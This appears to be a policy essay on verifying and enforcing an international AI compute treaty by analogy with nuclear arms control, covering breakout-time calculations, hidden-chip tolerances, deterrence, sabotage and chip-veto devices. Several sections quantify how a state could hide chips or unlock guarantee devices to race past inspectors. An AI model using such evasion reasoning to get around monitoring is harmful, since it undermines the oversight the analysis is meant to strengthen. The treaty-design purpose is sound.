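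Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, expressed the same idea as a test for treaties in the 1980s. Verification was effective, he argued, if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit", according to the New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. In symbols,

detection time + response time < breakout time

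Nitze's test tolerates small violations that inspectors miss, so somebody has to decide which violations are significant. According to the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, arguments about this often conceal a disagreement over whether arms control is desirable at all.

### Breakout time for AI

For a training run, the equivalent formula is

time = FLOP needed ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

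Utilisation, the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, is about a third in large runs. The table uses 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Size of run | Full speed | Half speed | A third of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 10^24 FLOP | 12 days | 23 days | 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | 10^24 FLOP | 28 hours | 2.3 days | 3.5 days |
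| 10,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 116 days | 231 days | 11 months |
| 100,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 12 days | 23 days | 5 weeks |

The first row corresponds to MIRI's rule that nobody may keep more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. MIRI notes that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and that inspectors might notice it. A cheater with 10,000 hidden chips, about the smallest number that inspectors can reliably find, could finish a run at MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP over a long weekend, too quickly for any government to respond.

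Realistic utilisation triples the times, but a cheater could recover some of the difference by training with less precise numbers, since an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The formula also leaves out failed attempts, small experiments and later training, which would add weeks or months, though a cheater could do much of this work before the violation began.

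The formula can also be solved for the number of hidden chips a treaty can tolerate. An H100 running at a third of full speed performs about 10^22 FLOP in a year.

| FLOP needed for a dangerous system | Hidden chips that leave a margin of one year | Hidden chips that leave a margin of three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 95 | 380 |
| 10^25 | 950 | 3,800 |
| 10^26 | 9,500 | 38,000 |
| 10^27 | 95,000 | 380,000 |

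If inspectors can rule out hidden clusters only above 10,000 chips, a one-year margin requires that a dangerous system take at least 10^26 FLOP to train. If they can rule out only clusters above 100,000 chips, the system must take at least 10^27 FLOP, about twice the largest training runs of 2025. Neither condition is safe to assume, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

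Three months may be too short anyway. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks with the company's cooperation, and a government trying to hide something would take longer to investigate.

### The same cheating against smaller stocks

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin pointed out in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that a few hidden missiles change little when both sides keep large forces, but could decide a war if deep cuts leave both with almost none. A treaty that permits only small forces therefore needs much better inspection than one that permits large forces.

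The same holds for chips. In the table, two parties each declare the same stock, and one of them also hides 50,000 H100-equivalents.

| Declared stock of each party | Hidden chips as a share of it | Cheater's advantage in compute | Time for the declared stock to perform 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 1.05 to 1 | 3.5 days |
| 100,000 | 50% | 1.5 to 1 | 5 weeks |
| 10,000 | 500% | 6 to 1 | 11 months |

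At a third of full speed, the 50,000 hidden chips would take about ten weeks to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. A victim with a million declared chips could match that run in half a week once it found out. With only 10,000 chips, it would finish about nine months after the cheater if both started together.

A country could plausibly hide 50,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Evading American export controls is easier than evading a treaty's inspectors, but smuggling on this scale shows how many chips can go missing when nobody tracks them from the factory.

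Plan A is the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid an AI race. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it started a year before the deal. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone later detects the diversion.

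A smaller stock leaves less to steal, which keeps the cheater's share at these percentages, but only if the world's stock is already small when the diversion happens. Chips that a government hides before signing stay hidden when everyone else cuts, so their share of what remains rises. A treaty that cuts an existing stock therefore has the problem that Schelling and Halperin described, while one signed before the chips exist might largely avoid it.

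A larger permitted stock of chips protects better against secret cheating, but it makes open cheating faster. The last column of the table is also the time a party would need to perform 10^26 FLOP if it expelled the inspectors and used its declared chips. With a million chips, it could finish before most governments had agreed on how to respond. The researcher Tom Davidson has criticised Plan A for leaving such "dry tinder", a large supply of monitored compute that developers could quickly redirect if the rules collapsed.

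A party can also leave legally, since many treaties let members withdraw after a notice period. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares that period with the time needed to build a data centre for a frontier training run. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take 12 months, and the fastest completed expansion of a frontier site took around four. Most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier survey have notice periods longer than four months. Notice gives the other parties some time to prepare, but if the departing party already has the chips, the formula above suggests it could complete several large runs in four months.

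### Where the comparison with uranium fails

A cheater who already has a strong AI model can skip the most expensive part of the work. Training that model for another 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's limit, would take 10,000 hidden chips about eight hours at a third of full speed. Iran's low-enriched uranium gave it a similar head start, halving its breakout time in Heinonen's table. But inspectors can weigh uranium, and under the deal Iran shipped most of its enriched stock to Russia. A model's parameters, or weights, are a file that anyone with access can copy, and no inspector can prove that a government has kept no copy.

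Better technology shortens breakout time for both nuclear weapons and AI. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) calculated that Iran's plan to install more advanced centrifuges would cut its breakout time to four months by the thirteenth year of the nuclear deal. Iran would have had to build those centrifuges, and inspectors could have counted them, whereas a better training method needs no new hardware. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a violation that would take a year at signing would take four months a year later, and about six weeks the year after that.

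AI models already help to build their successors, whereas having half the uranium for a bomb does not make the other half easier to enrich. As a treaty allowed more capable models, breakout time would therefore shrink faster than it would without this help.

The biggest difference from nuclear breakout is that negotiators don't know how much compute a dangerous AI system needs, whereas physicists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs. For 10,000 hidden chips running at a third of full speed, the breakout time is 3.5 days if a dangerous system takes 10^24 FLOP and 11 months if it takes 10^26. An error of that size in the compute estimate matters more than anything inspectors could do to speed up detection.

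### Estimates for an AI pause

Few people have published breakout times for an AI agreement. *AI breakout time*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, proposed modelling an AI pause on the Iran deal. The essay would set the limit so that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted models to dangerous ones, meaning AI that can improve itself without humans or help people carry out biological attacks. The target is longer than Iran's because estimates for AI are less certain. If a three-year estimate turned out to be three times too long, governments would still have a year.

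The author also thinks self-improving AI is only one or two years away at the current pace, so a freeze at today's frontier would already miss the target. The essay suggests destroying the weights of the strongest models, including GPT-6, or cutting the number of chips each party may hold. As with the limits on Iran, a treaty could permit a better model if it permitted fewer chips. These figures are the author's guesses. The essay also puts the best open-weight models only six to eight months behind the leaders, and since nobody can recall open weights, deleting the closed ones would set a cheater back by at most that much.

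*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how the margin for cheating changes during a pause, with a follower that starts six months behind the leader. If the leader stopped and the follower secretly continued, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, because copying provides most of its progress at first but less as the gap closes. However, chips keep accumulating during the pause, and the model assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating after complying for one year therefore needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7, even though its visible gap with the leader has not changed.

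Gan then asks when cheating stops being worthwhile. In the example, each country values the pause at 2.5, a successful secret breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A cheater that is caught in time ends up in the race. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1.0 × p ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32%. Inspectors can achieve this quite cheaply when they have 12 months to find a violation, but they have to look about twice as hard when they have 5.7. After 18.9 months, the cost of monitoring exceeds what the countries gain from the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, it could not begin.

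Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. A 32% chance of being caught means that 68% of attempts would succeed, which a government afraid of catastrophe might not accept. The result also depends on treating the moment the follower passes the paused leader as decisive. In the same model, if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months before resuming, the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first. The result is more worrying for rivals of similar strength. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for the agreement to start at the example's monitoring costs.

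### Lengthening the margin

One remedy is to permit a large stock and monitor it closely. In Plan A the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 1.5 million hidden chips would be less than 1% of the total. The parties could try to slow an open breakout by dividing the chips into small groups and restricting the connections between them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that this offers limited protection. A link no faster than a 5G phone connection might be enough to include a group in a larger training run, and a government that abandoned the treaty could replace the network equipment.

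Removing chips addresses an open breakout more directly. Under the nuclear deal, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from more than 19,000 to 6,104. Governments could likewise destroy AI chips or move them to monitored sites in a third country. But if they remove only the chips they can find, any hidden chips will make up a larger share of what remains, so inspectors should look for those before the cuts. Governments could also reduce a large declared stock in stages as they grew more confident in the search.

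Controls on chip factories help with both problems because they limit how many chips anyone can add, openly or in secret. The chip supply chain is also narrower than the one for centrifuges. ASML makes only about 60 of the most advanced chip-printing machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each, while, according to *AI breakout time*, several countries can supply centrifuge parts. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because its compute keeps growing, so halting compute growth would keep that time from shrinking further. Hidden chips would also age without being replaced.

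These controls would weaken if a state built its own supply chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that chip-based monitoring could withstand years of open defiance by a country making its own unregulated chips. China already has an AI chip industry.

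## Whether smaller stocks can still deter

A government that gives up chips under a treaty has fewer left to respond with if another country cheats, or to deter a country that never signed. Nuclear planners had the same worry about warheads. They argued for decades over how few would still deter an attack, using estimates of the damage those warheads would do. Negotiators of AI limits lack comparable estimates.

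### How much was enough

The American standard for deterrence in the 1960s was assured destruction. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, US defence secretary McNamara (1967) defined it as a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any attacker, even after a surprise first strike. The ability had to be real, and the attacker had to believe that the United States had it and was willing to use it.

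To size the force, officials had to decide how much damage counted as "unacceptable". Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office, wrote that officials set the threshold at destroying 20% to 25% of the Soviet population and 50% of Soviet industry. They described this as the secretary's judgement, which the president and Congress accepted. A State Department historical note gives their estimates of the effects of a retaliatory attack.

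| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |

The second hundred warheads raised the share of people killed by 6 percentage points and the share of industry destroyed by 13, and Enthoven and Smith found that warheads beyond those added little for their cost. The standard is therefore near the point where extra warheads stopped being worth buying, and it is not based on knowledge of how many deaths Soviet leaders would have tolerated.

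In his speech, McNamara said that 400 delivered weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. Part of the surplus was insurance against weapons being lost in a first strike or failing to get through. But Brookings' *How Much Was Enough?* lists official estimates of the number needed, and they varied enormously.

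| Source of the estimate | Date | Number judged sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Admiral Arleigh Burke | 1957 | 232 warheads |
| General Maxwell Taylor | 1960 | "A few hundred" missiles |
| Robert McNamara | 1964 | 400 equivalent megatons |
| Harold Brown, former defence secretary | 1990 | 1,000 warheads |
| Thomas Reed, in a report for Strategic Command | Early 1990s | About 5,000 weapons |
| National Security Council | 1995 | 2,500 weapons (the Joint Chiefs of Staff refused) |

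The largest figure is more than 20 times the smallest. Much of the spread comes from disagreement about what the weapons are for. A few hundred warheads can destroy a country's cities, but a government that also wants to destroy the enemy's missiles before they are launched needs thousands, and more each time the enemy adds missiles.

Counting warheads also hides differences in size, much as counting chips does. "Equivalent megatons" correct for this. The area a bomb flattens grows more slowly than its yield, so planners use

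equivalent megatons = number of warheads × (yield in megatons)^(2/3)

By this formula, a 100-kiloton warhead counts as about 0.22 equivalent megatons, so it would take about 1,860 of them to reach 400. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) calculated that one such warhead would still destroy about 50 square kilometres, home to about 100,000 people in a typical large city.

### Minimum deterrence

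Supporters of minimum deterrence think a small force is enough if it can destroy an attacker's cities. Some would accept a fair chance that a handful of warheads survived. The main objection is that a small force invites a first strike, because an attacker could hope to destroy all of it. A critic in The New York Review of Books made this point against the claim that a country planning only to retaliate could manage with fewer weapons. The critic argued that such a country might need more, because it would have to have enough left after an all-out attack for a devastating reply.

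The reply is that deterrence depends more on how many warheads would survive an attack than on how many a country has beforehand. If 10% of 1,000 land-based warheads survive, 100 are left, but if 90% of Burke's 232 survive at sea, 209 are left. Burke's warheads would have fitted on 15 Polaris submarines, which carried 16 missiles each, but he wanted 45 submarines, with 29 always on patrol. Those 29 would have carried 464 warheads, so the Soviet navy would have had to sink more than half of these submarines almost at once to leave fewer than 232 warheads.

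*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* gives the ten-year cost, in millions of dollars, of a thousand pounds of surviving missile payload.

| Missile | Payload owned | Payload that survives a light Soviet attack | Payload that survives a heavy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman II, in underground silos | 4.5 | 6.9 | 62.0 |
| Polaris A-3, on submarines | 14.2 | 31.8 | 31.8 |

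A Polaris missile costs three times as much to own as the cheaper kind, but half as much per missile that survives a heavy attack. A treaty that counted only missiles owned would therefore push both sides towards the cheaper kind, which is easier to destroy.

Large forces can also make a rival less secure. McNamara wrote that the Soviets seemed to see American missiles as a possible first-strike threat, just as the Americans saw Soviet missiles. A government that fears for its missiles may build more of them, or keep them ready to launch within minutes, which makes a launch on a false alarm more likely. George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment argues that governments should now ask how much is too much rather than how much is enough. A cap on AI has to answer both questions, because it must be low enough to prevent the danger and high enough to let the countries that accept it protect themselves.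 A level that does both may not exist.

### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and let each side inspect the other's, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Russia offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did too. Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* explains that Washington was not interested because it did not want to restrict itself while China was building up.

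*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports in February of a handshake deal in which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months. Such a deal conflicts with Kommersant's account, in which the two countries have no limits, unwritten understandings or talks on new limits for the first time since the 1970s. A few Cold War agreements to prevent accidents are still in force, but they do not restrict arsenals.

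Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a declaration promising dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China has little reason to accept a shared limit, since it has more than 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000 (Daily Sabah, *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*). France, also outside the treaty, plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

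A race does not start immediately when a limit ends. NIPP's *A New Strategic Review for a New Age* (2025), from an American think tank that favours stronger nuclear forces, found that the US would be largely limited to available weapons until the early 2030s. Data centres take about a year to build, so there would be much less time to negotiate a new AI limit after one lapsed.

A growing outsider can undo a limit between two parties even while it is far smaller than either of them. The naval powers planned for this in their 1930 London treaty, which let a signatory exceed its limits if a country outside the treaty built enough ships to threaten it. An AI treaty could include a similar clause, but each member would have to accept the risk that others would use an outsider's growth as an excuse to exceed their limits.

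### Deterring a signatory from cheating

The most obvious threat against a country that breaks an AI limit is that everyone else will stop keeping it too. *Part III* of Aarne and Petrie's (2025) study of flexHEGs, sealed devices that would let AI chips report on themselves, examines when this threat is enough to deter violations. In its model, two blocs can keep an agreement or restart the race. Restarting the race improves a bloc's chance of winning but exposes both blocs to a risk of catastrophe, such as a great-power war or loss of control of the AI.

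A simplified version gives a value of 1 to keeping the present balance, v to winning the race, and 0 to losing it or to a catastrophe. If p is the cheater's chance of winning and c is the risk of catastrophe, cheating does not pay when

(1 − c) × p × v ≤ 1

| Cheater's chance of winning (p) | Catastrophe risk that deters, if winning is worth 1.5 times the balance | If winning is worth 3 times the balance |
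|---|---|---|
| 60% | None needed | 44% |
| 75% | 11% | 56% |
| 90% | 26% | 63% |

Aarne and Petrie conclude that a perceived risk of around 10% could be enough if winning is worth about 1.5 times the balance and a cheater has at most a 75% chance of winning. The table shows how much this depends on both conditions. A government that thinks AI will give the winner lasting dominance would value winning far more, and few governments believe the risk of catastrophe is above 50%.

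The size of the permitted stock affects p. Hidden chips give a cheater a bigger advantage when everyone else has few, as the breakout-time calculations show. A low cap therefore weakens the threat to resume the race more than it weakens other threats. A government could preserve that threat by keeping power stations, buildings and skilled staff ready for chips it does not yet have, but its rival could do the same.

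Aarne and Petrie also think agreements that only check what chips do would probably be more stable than agreements in which the chips enforce the rules themselves. If checking catches one side cheating, the other can stop complying the same day, and the threat to do so works best when it can be carried out immediately. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that had secretly found a way to unlock its own could race ahead while everyone else was still bound.

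### A veto over each other's chips

A government could also threaten to switch off the cheater's hardware. In the simplest version that Aarne and Petrie describe, AI chips would need a signed operating licence to keep working, and each bloc of states could withhold its signature from the others. They do not expect anyone to use this veto regularly. It is meant to give a lagging country some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

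This kind of deterrence does not require a large stock. A country with a thousand chips could threaten a rival with a million. Of the threats considered here, only this one would grow as the rival's stock grew.

However, a bloc might use its veto in a trade dispute or a war. By December 2026, banks, hospitals and more than a billion people depend on AI, so the power to turn it off would resemble the power to turn off the electricity. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the devices could always permit small clusters and some approved work, such as running models that the parties consider safe. Turning off only the training of new models would do less harm, so it is easier to believe that a government would do it.

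Who holds power depends on which signatures the licence requires. If a chip needs a signature from every bloc, any one of them can stop it. If a signature from any one of several states is enough, they can switch a chip off only if they all agree. This protects against abuse, but no state has a veto it can use in bargaining.

The veto could be very effective against a signatory that has installed the devices, but it is useless against a country that never joined or has switched to ordinary chips of its own.

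### Holding off a country that never signed

A country outside the treaty can keep adding chips while the members stay at their cap. If it starts with 50,000 H100-equivalents and doubles its stock every year, it would match a member with 10 million in about 7.6 years, a member with one million in 4.3 years, and a member with 100,000 in one year. Cutting the cap tenfold lets the outsider catch up about 3.3 years sooner, whatever its starting size.

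Members can lengthen these times by refusing to sell chips to the outsider. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that only states whose AI rules an international agency had certified should be able to import the most advanced chips. He argues that this would be easier than controlling nuclear exports. Each type of dual-use equipment on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Members could threaten to withhold chips even if they had no AI chips of their own, as long as they controlled the companies that produce them.

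The American controls on China show what weakens such a threat. Just Security, a national security website, points out that Chinese companies have smuggled and rented chips, and have also found ways to train good models with less hardware. American policy has also been hard to predict. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Trump administration put a tariff on some advanced chips weeks after relaxing its licensing rules, and around the same time let TSMC ship American chipmaking tools to its factories in China. A buyer that expects the rules to shift has less reason to change its behaviour.

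Fear of retaliation weakens the threat further. NDTV reported that Washington had held back from sanctioning Chinese companies that copied American models, after a truce in which China kept exporting rare earths and the United States cut tariffs. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the November rule on overseas data centres as designed to tighten controls without antagonising Beijing too much. China is therefore a poor test of how chip denial would work against most other countries, which have no chip industry and no comparable means of retaliating.

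If China stayed outside a treaty, the members would have to deter a country they cannot easily deny chips to. Salib and Goldstein's threat to hold back China's development would then be most useful for persuading it to join. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers some reassurance, because a country that learns by copying the leaders would slow down if they did. But this would restrain an outsider only while it was behind, and less as it caught up.

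### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, considered a harsher threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Fujimoto and Benz summarize it in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage.

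Hendrycks and his co-authors described how a government might escalate against the project, first spying on it and secretly spoiling its training runs, then attacking the power or cooling of its data centres, and finally bombing them. They thought the United States and China were already in this position, because large data centres are easy to damage and hard to defend. They also recommended building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

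Despite its name, MAIM works mainly by denial. Assured destruction makes an attacker's loss far greater than anything it could gain, whereas sabotage only stops the project. If a project costs C, would be worth V if it succeeded, and has a probability q of being stopped by rivals, a government would still go ahead when

(1 − q) × V > C

If success is worth ten times the cost, rivals must have a 90% chance of stopping the project to make it unattractive, and a 99% chance if success is worth a hundred times the cost. Rivals could add punishment, such as sanctions or a threat of war, but a government would take great risks to obtain an AI advantage large enough to frighten its rivals into sabotage.

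Several critics doubt that states could stop projects so reliably. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that governments could not easily tell when a rival was close to a decisive system, and that sabotage might only delay it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also focuses on the difficulty of seeing a rival's progress. A state might miss a breakthrough that needed little compute, or attack an ordinary project by mistake.

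Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that states do not need a perfect view of a rival's laboratory, because spies can penetrate large organisations and big data centres are hard to hide. They also thought a threat could deter without a precise red line, which is plausible because nuclear powers have often been vague about what would make them retaliate. But a vague threat is less useful to a government that wants to develop AI without provoking an attack.

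Events since then have mostly supported the critics. Anthropic's 2026 models show that a developer can reach the frontier without a giant training run that a rival would easily spot. If AI assistance with research drives much of the progress, as METR believes, an attacker would have to disrupt many smaller jobs to have much effect.

Sabotage needs intelligence officers, skilled hackers and perhaps missiles, but not a million chips. A strong cyberattack model would help. A low cap might even make sabotage easier, because a treaty would oblige each member to declare where its chips are, and the list that reassures inspectors could also help an attacker choose targets. Governments would have to weigh this before signing. The threat of a missile strike, the last step in escalation, is hard to believe against a nuclear power. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, but Iran had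 no nuclear weapons.

### Deterring cyberattacks and biological weapons

A country or group could misuse AI without breaking any limit, by running somebody else's model on a modest number of chips. If the attacker is a state and the victim can identify it, the victim can respond with sanctions, conventional force or, in the worst case, nuclear weapons. None of these depends on how many AI chips the victim owns. A criminal gang may be impossible to identify, so the victim has to make the attack fail.

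Governments already try to do this by keeping the best models away from possible attackers. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported in July that American officials were using export controls to decide which models companies could release, partly because they feared that users in China might attack American infrastructure. China was moving towards closing its most capable models and restricting them to approved users, because it feared American attacks on its own networks. Neither measure works on open-weight models.

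Defenders can also find the holes first, with the help of AI, which is very good at this. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had come to light in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI, and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4%. Attackers have used only about 1.4% of the flaws recorded this year, so the backlog is less alarming than its size suggests, although an attacker with a good model can choose among the rest.

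A larger stock of chips would do little to shorten this backlog. Suppose a defender wants a model with 100 billion active parameters to examine 100 million lines of code, or roughly a billion tokens, and write a thousand tokens of reasoning for each token it reads. At two FLOP per parameter per token, this takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP. A thousand H100s running at a third of full speed would finish in a week. A country with 100,000 chips could check a hundred such programs at once, but people would still have to test each repair and install it on every hospital computer that needs it.

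A cap could even give defenders time to catch up on repairs, because models that stopped improving would eventually stop finding new kinds of flaw. But models built outside the cap could keep improving, and a better model may find flaws that a thousand copies of a weaker one would miss. Bessent's argument for keeping the American technological lead is therefore stronger as a case for giving defenders better models than for having more chips.

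Defence against biological attack depends even less on compute. Terrorists who obtain instructions from a model still need materials, equipment and skill. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting their guarantee devices into DNA synthesis machines, so that the machines won't make sequences found in extremely dangerous pathogens. Vaccines, protective equipment and early detection of outbreaks would make an attack less deadly and therefore less tempting. Researchers may want powerful models to design vaccines, but a treaty could exempt that work, as MIRI's draft would.

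### Which threats need a large stock

| Threat | What it depends on | Need for a large AI stock | Where it works worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resuming the race | Chips, electricity and staff ready to restart | High | Against a cheater with many hidden chips |
| Sanctions and chip denial | Trade and control of chip factories | None | Against a country that makes its own chips |
| Sabotage | Intelligence, hackers and weapons | Low | Against small or hidden projects |
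| Veto over chips | Guarantee devices and a signing key | None | Against a country that never installed them |
| Stronger defences | Good models and fast repairs | Moderate | Against an attacker with a better model |

Deterrence is a weaker reason to keep millions of chips than it first appears, because only the threat to resume the race clearly needs a large stock. A country with a small stock could still threaten a member that cheats with tariffs or a blockade. But resuming the race is the threat that members can make most readily today, because nobody has built the chip veto, sabotage is dangerous, and sanctions invite retaliation. A low cap would therefore be safer once the parties had made the alternatives work.

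The members' combined stock matters more for deterring an outsider than for deterring each other. If they would help one another, five countries with 200,000 chips each would together have as much compute as one with a million. Nuclear alliances offer similar protection, but an ally has to believe that its protector would act. Countries that had just cut their stocks might be reluctant to use what was left to defend someone else.

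### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Warheads are useful only as a threat, so a country can retire 500 of them without taking away anything its citizens use. Companies and hospitals use AI chips every day, so cutting the stock would raise prices and lengthen waits for computing long before anyone tested whether the cut had weakened deterrence. Daily use also helps a government that worries about having too few chips in a crisis, because it could move them from customers to research or defence. Its reserve is therefore much larger than the share it normally devotes to either.

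AI chips are also much easier to destroy than submarines. A hundred thousand of them might fill a single site, and a country that kept its whole permitted stock there could lose it in one attack. Spreading the same chips over ten sites would help, but each site would have about 10,000, close to the smallest number inspectors can reliably find. Smaller sites would protect the chips better but make cheating easier. A government can at least copy its models' parameters and store them in many places, which it can't do with a warhead.

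There is no agreed measure of damage for calculating how large a stock is enough to deter. McNamara's analysts could estimate deaths for each additional megaton because a warhead has much the same effect on any city. The effect of a cyberattack depends on the victim's software, which may change between the threat and the attack. A country can also test a nuclear bomb without making the weapon less useful, but it cannot easily prove that it has a powerful cyberweapon, because showing how it works lets the victim fix the flaw it exploits.

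Fujimoto and Benz point to further differences. Private companies lead AI development, advances can come from small laboratories, and the technology changes too quickly for slow negotiations. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could measure the neutrons a Soviet missile gave off to tell whether it was a forbidden type or a permitted one that looked identical. No instrument can distinguish a dangerous AI model from a harmless one in this way.

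The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how much being ahead matters. After the first few hundred warheads, more weapons added little destructive power, which is why a country with 1,000 could deter one with 5,000. With AI, a lead could grow by itself if better models speed up research. Aarne and Petrie warn that such growth might eventually undermine nuclear deterrence too, for example by making missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. A country that was behind might then have no effective threat left, whatever the treaty allowed it to own.

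For now, a nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI can still threaten devastating retaliation for an attack on its existence. Aarne and Petrie expect such states to demand limits on the leader early, while their weapons can still deter, instead of accepting a promise that the leader will never develop technology to defeat those weapons. If Aarne and Petrie are right, the leader will face the most pressure to accept a cap while its lead is still small.

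## Why capability matters as well as quantity

A government that accepts a cap needs to know what the chips it keeps could do in a crisis. A chip's usefulness depends on the model it runs, so its effect is not fixed the way a warhead's is.

A threat deters only if the other side believes that the party making it can carry it out in time. That depends on how many weapons or chips the party has, how good they are and how quickly it can use them. Two stocks of the same size can differ in quality and readiness, so a count alone cannot show that a threat is credible. Quantity still matters, because even good weapons may be useless if there are too few.

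### What a warhead has to do

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, made this argument about nuclear weapons in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He was answering a journalist's claim that even an attacker with 10,000 warheads and missiles would have to be mad to strike a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter calculated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving such an attack, even if the ten were kept in very strong shelters at separate bases.

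He listed six hurdles for any force meant to strike back. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets. For the last five, a simple calculation is

targets destroyed = weapons owned × survival × command × reach × penetration × accuracy

where each factor after the first is the share of weapons that clears that hurdle. Suppose a country owns 1,000 bombs, and the shares are 20%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 80%. It would destroy about 81 targets. Owning twice as many bombs would double the result, but if the order to retaliate never arrives, the result is zero however many bombs there are.

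India tried to write a doctrine around these requirements without choosing a number of weapons. In August 1999 its National Security Advisory Board released a draft policy of "credible minimum deterrence", reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*. The size of the force would depend on threats, technology and national security needs, but it would have to survive a surprise attack and repeated later ones, retaliate accurately and promptly, and stay under the control of the prime minister or a designated successor. The weapons would be spread among aircraft, mobile land-based missiles and sea-based forces.

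India's government adopted a modified version of the draft in January 2003. The approach lets India keep a smaller force than its rivals because it does not have to match their totals. But "minimum" does not specify a level that a rival could check, and under the draft, India would accept no restraints on research and development.

### How SALT I limited launchers but not warheads

In May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union reached an Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the figures.

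| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launch tubes at the start | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launch tubes allowed if the country scrapped older launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Warheads | No limit | No limit |

The Soviet Union started with about 38% more launchers. According to *SALT II*, an official Pentagon history, the higher Soviet ceiling was meant to balance American advantages in warheads and accuracy. But the agreement did not stop either side from improving its missiles, so the Soviet Union could close the gap in quality while keeping its extra launchers.

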